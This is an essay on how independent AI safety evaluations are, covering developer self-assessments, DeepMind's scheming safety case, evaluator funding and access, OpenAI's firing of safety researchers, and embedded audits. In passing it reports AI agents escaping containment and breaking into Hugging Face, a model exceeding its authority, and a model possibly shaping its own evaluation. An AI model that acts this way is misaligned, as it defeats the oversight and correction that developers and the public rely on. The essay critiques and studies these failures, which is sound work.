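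The critics disclosed that they had a stake too. Cohere competes with Meta and Google on the same leaderboard, and its researchers began the study after they came to believe that one of their own models was getting too few votes. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere's private variants on the main leaderboard were part of their experiment, and that Cohere had submitted none before.

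By the same arithmetic, a developer would benefit on a hazard test from reporting the lowest of several scores. With 27 equally capable versions, that score would on average be two standard errors too low. Anthropic instead uses the highest score from any snapshot, which biases the result upward. This is the safer error when a high score leads to stronger protections.

### Days instead of months

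Chivers (2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*) summarised a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. A current tester called this "reckless", and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

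OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. A former technical employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in development. The company answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

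The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow subject), but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI said that no standard required fine-tuning in these tests, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

All three accounts rely on one newspaper story, and the critics they quote are unnamed. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort, because an automated system may run overnight tests that once took a team weeks. The story shows that testers had less time, but not that more time would have changed any decision.

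A shortage of time tends to favour release, even if the testers have no wish to mislead anyone, because longer testing is more likely to uncover problems. On a hazard test, extra time allows more attempts, better tools and further training, which can reveal more ability but can't remove any that testers have already found. On a propensity test, extra time gives testers more chances to catch rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a team that makes 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it, while a team that makes 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%.

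Anthropic acknowledged similar pressure in its system card for Opus 4.6. Its staff used the model itself to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand, which could let a misaligned model influence its own evaluation. It thought the risk was small in this case, partly because it had found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had coherent, dangerous aims. This reasoning is somewhat circular if it relied on tests the model had helped to repair.

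All Things How, a technology website, reports that Anthropic gave a nearly final draft of its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 to another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, for review. The review noted that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure and with less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. An automated reviewer has no financial stake in a launch, but Anthropic trained this one and could choose whether to publish its comments.

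### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's safety framework included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out if a model scored below set levels on shorter tasks. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate such a job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

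These employees were well placed to judge because they knew both the job and the model, but they worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who didn't expect the model to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in such a survey.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the survey. Anthropic gave METR the list of questions and a summary of how it had followed up the answers. The main question asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even if every employee had chosen "unlikely", the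 survey could not have established that the risk was very low.

The survey's wording may have suggested the desired answer. Its title referred to ASL-4, the stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic might have to adopt, and its introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this framing a minor problem and the coarse answer options a significant one. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because of its earlier trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity.

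Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with the other 11, some of whom could also have misread the question. New York's teachers made a similar one-sided check when they re-marked only papers that had narrowly failed. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

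One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic's statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold was therefore inaccurate, and the error favoured the company. METR suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to correct its risk report. The distortion was small, and it came to light because an outsider could see the details behind the summary.

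METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied partly on its own tests and on several months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate on its own, so a developer's self-assessment can be correct even when the evidence behind it wouldn't have revealed an error.

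METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully replacing anyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. By July 2026, Anthropic was judging its models against a threshold that included dramatic acceleration. It concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross that threshold and was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers.

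In September 2026 Anthropic also announced that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Such ratings are cheap enough to cover far more work than 16 employees could judge, but the rating model may share errors with the model it rates. It also isn't obvious whether the company would want the figure to be high or low, because a high figure impresses customers but alarms regulators.

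Anthropic limited how much depended on the survey. If a model was above the threshold, the company would have had to produce a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. But to avoid relying on such a subjective judgement, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A biased answer to the survey would therefore have saved the company less work than before that promise.

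### Six outsiders and DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it to see what outsiders would find. Their team of six spent about a day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

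DeepMind argues that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If a model could cause such harm without having both, even accurate test results would not establish safety.

The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge the claim about stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The damage in both cases came from access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls, without stealth.

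DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was below that level, so the CrowdStrike accident is the better counterexample. Neither accident shows how often a deliberate saboteur would get past the same controls, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim. DeepMind described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, while the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI oversight with the oversight of employees.

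They also had to supply their own definition of severe harm because DeepMind's case didn't contain one. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

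The reviewers thought the stealth results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. They judged the situational awareness results the same way. DeepMind's measurements could therefore be sound, but its conclusion went beyond them, which is a failure of validity at the stage of interpretation.

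This review is the most direct test of self-assessment described here, and it shows that outsiders with little access could find substantial gaps in a developer's argument. It doesn't establish that DeepMind's interests caused those gaps. Barrett and colleagues say the gaps reflect the current state of the field and that their criticism isn't unique to DeepMind. They also praise the company for publishing the case and its evaluations, and for identifying some of the weaknesses itself. Isolating the effect of incentives would require comparing the case with one written about the same model by equally skilled people who had no stake in the result.

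The reviewers also brought their own outlook. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter DeepMind's confirmation bias, and they used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield had helped develop. Some of their objections are that DeepMind departed from the method's conventions, and these matter less than the missing definitions. Some of the documents they found missing may exist inside DeepMind. They also applied the standard for a deployment decision, which would be too strict if DeepMind intended the case only as research.

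### Results that count against the developer

Developers also publish and act on results that hurt them. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, and had to add costly protections. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the successor hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

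To see how much weight to give such results, suppose that one model in five is above a danger threshold. A tester with no stake in the result detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the models below it. A tester who prefers a low result investigates less and questions every positive result, and so detects only 50% and wrongly flags only 2%.

| | Tester with no stake | Tester who prefers a low result |
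|---|---|---|
| Chance that a model reported as below the threshold is above it | 3% | 11% |
| Chance that a model reported as above the threshold is above it | 69% | 86% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an interested tester is slower to raise an alarm and more careful to rule out false ones. Its warnings are then more credible than a disinterested tester's, and its reassurances are less credible. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore good evidence that something was wrong with the model and that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail. The decision reveals little about how many problems the company's tests miss, because a missed problem leads to an ordinary release and no announcement.

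The shelving is stronger evidence of restraint than the Critical rating. OpenAI released Astra despite that rating, and a high cyber rating can help sell a model. A model that exceeds its authority is hard to sell, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch by shelving it. But the shelving was also partly in OpenAI's interest, because customers would have discovered the fault and might have sued.

### Reasons to let developers test their own models

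One argument for letting developers assess their own models is that they have more access to them. Anthropic could test Opus 4.6 throughout its training and remove its safeguards to see how it behaved without them. Most outsiders see only the finished model, and a single late test can't show which abilities were growing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues favour outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but they accept that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and that interpreting those details takes expertise. Developers also know which prompts and tools bring out a model's abilities, just as Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft.

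Developers can also work faster than outside reviewers. The review of DeepMind's case took four person-months of work over three months and covered one response to one document. A developer that waited this long before each release would fall behind its competitors. Its own staff can test a model every week and have faults fixed before training ends. Barrett and colleagues recognise this commercial pressure and leave open whether outsiders could do a useful review more quickly.

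These are good reasons for developers to run tests, but weaker reasons for readers to accept the developers' interpretation of them. The errors in the staff survey and in DeepMind's definition of its claim didn't come from a lack of access or technical skill. METR noticed the survey's problems by reading the questions and answer options, which required much less access than running the tests would have. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries. Developers partly agree. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots.

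Developers separate some of these roles internally. At Anthropic, some teams test a model for dangerous abilities and another team criticises their report. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety framework then decide which safeguards apply. An internal critic has access and expertise that outsiders lack and can catch honest mistakes quickly. But everyone involved works for the same company, and the chief executive is responsible for its revenue as well as its safety.

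Liability provides another argument for self-assessment. The threat of lawsuits gives a developer more reason to want accurate results if it can't blame an outside certifier for approving the release. Barrett and colleagues likewise recommend that developers write their own safety cases and take responsibility for them, even when outsiders review them. The argument depends on whether courts can trace the harm to the model and whether the developer can pay. It is strongest for frequent, visible harms to customers and weakest for a rare catastrophe whose cost would exceed everything the company owns.

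Liability can also make a developer less willing to test for dangerous abilities. If a test finds one and the company releases the model anyway, a claimant can use the result as evidence that the company knew about it. A company without such a result can say it didn't know. Unless the law treats a failure to test as negligence in itself, lawyers may therefore advise companies to run fewer tests, or to report them more vaguely, in the areas where the results are most uncertain.

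## What makes an outside AI evaluator independent

When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it had less at stake than Anthropic did and could see more than the published summary. But an evaluator from a separate organisation can still lose something by reporting its findings, and the developer may control what the evaluator sees or publishes.

Independence comes in five kinds, each of which protects a report from a different threat.

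- Money: a critical report could cost the evaluator income from the developer, or from a donor with a stake in the result.
- Access: after a critical report, the developer could refuse to let the evaluator test its next model, or allow it less time and information.
- Career: the people who do the evaluation could lose the chance of a job at the developer, or lose money on shares they own in it.
- Publication: the developer could delay, cut or block the report.
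- Shared outlook: the evaluators could hold the same beliefs as the developer or their donors, and so fail to question them.

Evaluators may change what they write if their money, access or careers are threatened. A developer that controls publication can change what readers see, even if the evaluators write exactly what they found. Evaluators who share the developer's outlook can write a biased report without being threatened, and they may not notice the bias.

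Auditors depended on their clients mostly for money and future work. Access matters more in AI because developers have mostly chosen whether to admit outside testers, whereas the state required Gujarat's factories to let an auditor in.

### Four hard cases

A non-profit evaluator that charges developers nothing may still need their permission to test each model before release. If it publishes a critical report, the developer could refuse access to the next model, and donors may lose interest in an evaluator that no longer sees unreleased models. Evaluators can foresee this without the developer threatening them. The risk is smaller for evaluators that work with several developers, or that are so well known that excluding them would make a developer look bad.

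A commercial firm that is paid a fixed fee in advance can't lose that fee over a critical report, but the developer can hire someone else next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. For example, if the fee is $500,000 a year and the developer renews the contract 90% of the time after a favourable report but 60% of the time after a critical one, a critical report would lower the firm's expected income next year by $150,000 compared with a favourable one. A five-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would remove most of this pressure until the last year.

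A government institute can displease a developer without losing its funding, which comes from taxpayers. But if it tests by voluntary agreement, it needs the developer's permission, just as the non-profit does. It also answers to a government that may want to attract AI companies to the country. Its staff may hope to work for those companies later, since they pay far more than a public body can.

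Independence is hardest for a firm that sells training data to the companies whose models it ranks. Scale AI, a large seller of training data, began publishing rankings of AI models in 2024, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Suppose such a firm earns $50 million a year from one developer's data contract and $1 million from its rankings. If a low ranking raised the chance of losing that contract by 2 percentage points, the expected loss would be $1 million, as much as the firm earns from its rankings in a year.

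This firm's rankings could also favour its customers even if it grades every answer fairly. If the same experts write the training data and the test questions, the data will contain questions similar to those on the test, so models trained on it will do better than those of developers who bought nothing. If the firm discloses its sales, readers know to discount the ranking, but not by how much.

### Who pays the evaluators

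METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals. The UK AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate, and METR told CNBC it had accepted no payment for the work.

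METR can afford to refuse. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, while CNBC found that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures aren't directly comparable because donors may spread a commitment over several years, but the growth is large either way.

Developers give METR free tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would raise METR's costs across much of its work. METR's founder, Barnes, acknowledged in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was willing to take donations from developers' employees, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. According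 to *Why donate?*, METR no longer accepts any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes the opposite view on fees. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as assessors do in established industries, until the field develops a better mechanism. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on its findings, and any grant or investment from a company it evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. Even with these rules, Apollo could still lose repeat business if a developer dislikes its findings.

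So METR and Apollo accept different risks. METR's income doesn't depend on developers, but it needs donors to keep giving. Apollo can grow with demand for its services, but that demand comes from the companies it tests. Both need developers to grant them access, and neither funding model has an obvious advantage in getting it.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to ordinary consulting. Anthropic pays directly for the evaluators, who come from Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. CNBC quotes Anthropic as saying that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that pooled or government sources should fund it in the long term. Anthropic said it was paying because the work is important and urgent.

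Investors fund other firms. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. This funding lets a firm operate for a while without relying on any one customer, but its investors will eventually want it to earn the money back from customers.

Relying on donors is also risky if one donor dominates. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that no single funder should be essential to an evaluator's survival, and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that runs benchmarks, publishes its larger donations in *Funders*, which lists $22.7 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Publishing the amounts lets readers see Epoch's dependence on that funder but doesn't reduce it.

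### Access and the right to publish

METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had piloted early evaluations with OpenAI, Anthropic and others but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access. By 2026, it had worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A developer's permission determines much of what METR can study. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels each by the developer's involvement. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer. The three without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR also tests some other models after release without their developers' help, but those results come too late to inform the decision to release.

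Publication terms differ in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of developers by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the terms OpenAI offered evaluators for GPT-5. Evaluators could test the released model on their own and publish without OpenAI's approval. A non-disclosure agreement covered work done before release, so they needed OpenAI's approval to publish it, and OpenAI could redact the text. Evaluators were therefore less free to publish the results that mattered most to the release decision.

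OpenAI's stated reason is to protect confidential information, and redaction doesn't necessarily distort a report. Removing a description of a model's design leaves the finding intact, but removing any mention of one of three failed safeguards makes the model look safer. Readers usually can't tell which kind of redaction was made unless the evaluator can at least say whether the missing text would change the conclusion.

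METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 with more direct access and editorial independence than earlier evaluations had involved, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It gave each company a private report, and the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public one. METR says the companies had no editorial control, but a company could still make a conclusion less convincing by keeping the evidence for it out of the public report.

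METR also restricts what its own staff can know. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Developers would probably give METR less access without such rules, but the rules also mean that fewer colleagues can question the work before publication.

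Apollo Research treats each new project as secret by default and requires a reason to share more. It publishes selectively because some of its research could help people build dangerous systems. An evaluator may therefore leave something out of a report for safety reasons, and an outside reader can't tell whether it was left out for safety or to please a client.

Public funding hasn't given government institutes firm control over their access to models. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release but couldn't properly check whether the safeguards worked in their final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that this left the public relying on OpenAI's word, and that companies have no obligation to listen to the British institute or its American counterpart. The American centre has also stopped publishing its research,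 so readers can't see its findings even when no developer blocks them.

The two governments' institutes and the non-profits are also less separate than they appear. The British institute supports METR financially and works with it, so agreement between them about a model is somewhat less reassuring than agreement between two unconnected evaluators.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, who know where the problems are likely to be. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI told the news agency AFP that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

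Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them over their communication with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the only reason the company gave him, verbally and without details, was "the way I communicated with METR". Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

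Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for reading an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that she opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

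OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote on 9 October that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that some of it occurred in that work. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI objected to how the employees shared information and not to METR receiving it.

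Later in October, The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported how the inquiry had begun. On 1 September the news site The Information had published a story about a technique that made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, whom METR had hired as a contractor to help with the Hugging Face logs. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to the site.

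OpenAI's security officers asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on the chat app Signal. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. Balesni said he had shared a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible with Greenblatt after removing company secrets and getting permission to discuss it.

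Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published the details of its investigation, and the disappearing messages that might have cleared the three, or confirmed the company's suspicion, are probably gone. The timing fits both accounts, because OpenAI was looking for a leak and two of the people it dismissed had just spent the summer working with an evaluator whose report damaged the company.

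There had been disagreement about that work. The Journal reported that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Both concerns are reasonable. An evaluator that works for several rivals could do harm by revealing one company's design to another, even accidentally.

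The dismissals could make later evaluations less accurate even if OpenAI's account is right. An employee who doesn't know what he is allowed to say will probably answer only the questions an evaluator asks, and won't mention an incident the evaluator didn't know to ask about. Wang wrote on X that she feared staff would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The evidence that staff have already become more cautious comes mainly from the three dismissed researchers, who say former colleagues told them so.

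OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In both cases, the company and its employees disagreed about what staff could share with outsiders.

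A written rule would help with this, because an employee who follows it has a defence if somebody later objects. The three asked OpenAI for one in their letter. When Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access in October, it told its own employees to share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures (the internal design of its models).

However, the exception can limit what an evaluator is able to verify. Some architectures let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which the dismissed researchers had warned OpenAI about. An evaluator who can't see the architecture may have to take the developer's word for how much of a model's reasoning monitors can read.

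The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened. On 22 October OpenAI and METR published the results of a trial in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's monitoring system, and METR is a party to the agreements OpenAI signed in November. But METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the trial's findings.

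### Shared funders, staff and beliefs

The three dismissed employees had moved between evaluators and developers. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that such moves, together with shared funding, undermine evaluators' claim to be independent.

He was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, which asked developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traced the links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and its members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. For example, the head of Guidelight, a member of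 the Forum, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and had run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that also supports METR. A member of METR's board had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

In Bak-Coleman's summary, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks most people would answer yes if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator had a name like Cleaner Futures.

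The evaluators' rules on donations and shareholdings address part of this, and METR also promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an exit agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. She later commented that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a real or apparent conflict, that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and that OpenAI had told her informally it would release her from the promise.

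Bak-Coleman anticipated answers of this kind and finds them insufficient. He objects to the field's structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it, and selling shares doesn't change who funds the field. He is right that rules about individuals can't solve this problem. If most evaluators depend on a few donors with similar views, a recusal policy won't bring in anyone with different views.

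Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies is less convincing, because it assumes that evaluators' ties would make them too lenient. Tobacco companies wanted research that played down the dangers of smoking, but many donors to AI evaluators give because they think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator would please them by finding more danger. Bak-Coleman calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", and if he is right, the main concern is exaggeration. Former OpenAI employees who protected OpenAI would make the opposite error, and the same evaluator may have ties to both OpenAI and these donors.

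Shared beliefs may affect which tests evaluators run more than they affect the results. METR's mission is to learn whether developers are losing control of their most advanced systems. If all evaluators had this aim, they could report every result accurately and still neglect fraud, discrimination or the effects of chatbots on unhappy teenagers, and readers could not notice the gap from any single report.

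METR has also helped shape what it now assesses. It developed an early version of the approach behind developers' safety frameworks and was still helping companies write them, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Its staff also contributed to the Forum's standard on evaluators' independence. People who help write a policy are usually slower to see its flaws. METR has nevertheless criticised the general approach, arguing in a January 2025 article that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

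### Ties and biased results

Bak-Coleman documents evaluators' ties to the AI industry, which show that bias is possible. He doesn't identify a report that these ties made less accurate, but he doesn't need one for his main claim, which is about whether the public can trust the evaluators. A government that relies on evaluators needs people to believe them, and industry ties can weaken that belief even if every report is sound. Whether the reports are biased is a separate question, which the evaluators' published findings can help answer.

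METR has published several findings that developers wouldn't have chosen. METR's *Updates* lists new weaknesses that its staff found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems. In early 2026, METR assessed four companies and concluded that their internal AI agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, though they couldn't have made these hard to stop. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. That result was inconvenient for companies selling the tools, and it also didn't fit well with the view that AI is advancing dangerously fast.

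A developer can fix a weakness in its monitoring and thank the evaluator for finding it, but the Hugging Face report was much more damaging to OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal credits the report with helping create the conditions for a national panic about AI safety, and a researcher at Anthropic resigned days later with a public warning. METR still got access to OpenAI's monitoring systems that autumn and signed an agreement in November.

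This is the best evidence available that an evaluator can write a critical report without losing its access. But it is only one case, and an unusual one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators in, and dropping METR soon afterwards would have looked like punishment. A little-known evaluator whose critical report few people read would have had less protection.

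A few critical reports are also weaker evidence that an evaluator is unbiased than they seem. Suppose 90% of an unbiased evaluator's reports contain something critical, compared with 60% of a biased evaluator's. One critical report raises the odds that the evaluator is unbiased by a factor of only 1.5, and four in a row raise them by a factor of about five, if the reports are statistically independent. The factor of five also assumes that the four reports are the evaluator's latest. If a defender of the evaluator picks four critical reports from a long list, they are much weaker evidence, because a biased evaluator could supply them almost as easily as an unbiased one.

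Researchers would learn more by comparing evaluators with different ties. A Cochrane review of medical research, which Bak-Coleman links to, found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies. The comparison of Moody's and Standard & Poor's worked similarly, because both agencies had rated the same bonds. For AI, two evaluators with different funders would have to test the same model with the same access and time, and record their results before seeing each other's.

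METR's own list doesn't allow such a comparison. Its three reports without company involvement all concern Chinese models, while its partnerships were with American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Any difference in tone between the two groups of reports could just as well come from the models as from the developers' involvement.

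## Rules on who selects, pays and admits evaluators

Developers now make most of the decisions that shape an outside evaluation, including whom to admit, what to pay and what to show. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, treats this as normal and says developers engage outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. Most reforms proposed in 2025 and 2026 would take only one of these decisions away from the developer, so a reform that solves one problem may do nothing about another.

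### Access from inside the company

Embedded assessments, in which evaluators work on the developer's premises, mainly change what evaluators can see. An evaluator who tests a model through an API can't check which permissions the developer's AI agents have, whether its monitors catch misbehaviour, or whether anyone reads the alerts. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators can examine these things directly and follow up surprises as they arise. The developer can also protect its secrets better when outsiders view them in its offices.

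They recommend giving evaluators access to the same systems, documents and colleagues as employees who do similar risk assessments. If evaluators asked for more, the company would have to grant the request or give a specific reason for refusing. This would make it harder for the company to mislead evaluators by leaving something out, although it would still judge whether its own reasons were good enough.

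Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessments because a developer's systems change faster than yearly visits could track. Where that isn't yet feasible, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with further visits after serious incidents. A flexible end date keeps the evaluator from running out of time before reaching the difficult questions. But an evaluator on a continuous contract that the developer can cancel has more to lose than one hired for a single visit.

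Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. The developer would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. That would answer the complaint that readers can't tell a harmless redaction from a misleading one.

Escalation matters most when a finding is serious and too confidential to publish. The developer would make a senior employee responsible for responding, and unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would also publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted. Boards are responsible for a company's finances as well as its conduct, so the concerns would still go to people with a stake in the launch. Charnock and colleagues want particularly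 serious cases to reach a government body eventually, if the company's governance has failed.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In three weeks, one METR employee found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The pilot showed that such visits are possible and can be useful to the developer, but it provided little evidence about the systems the employee didn't examine.

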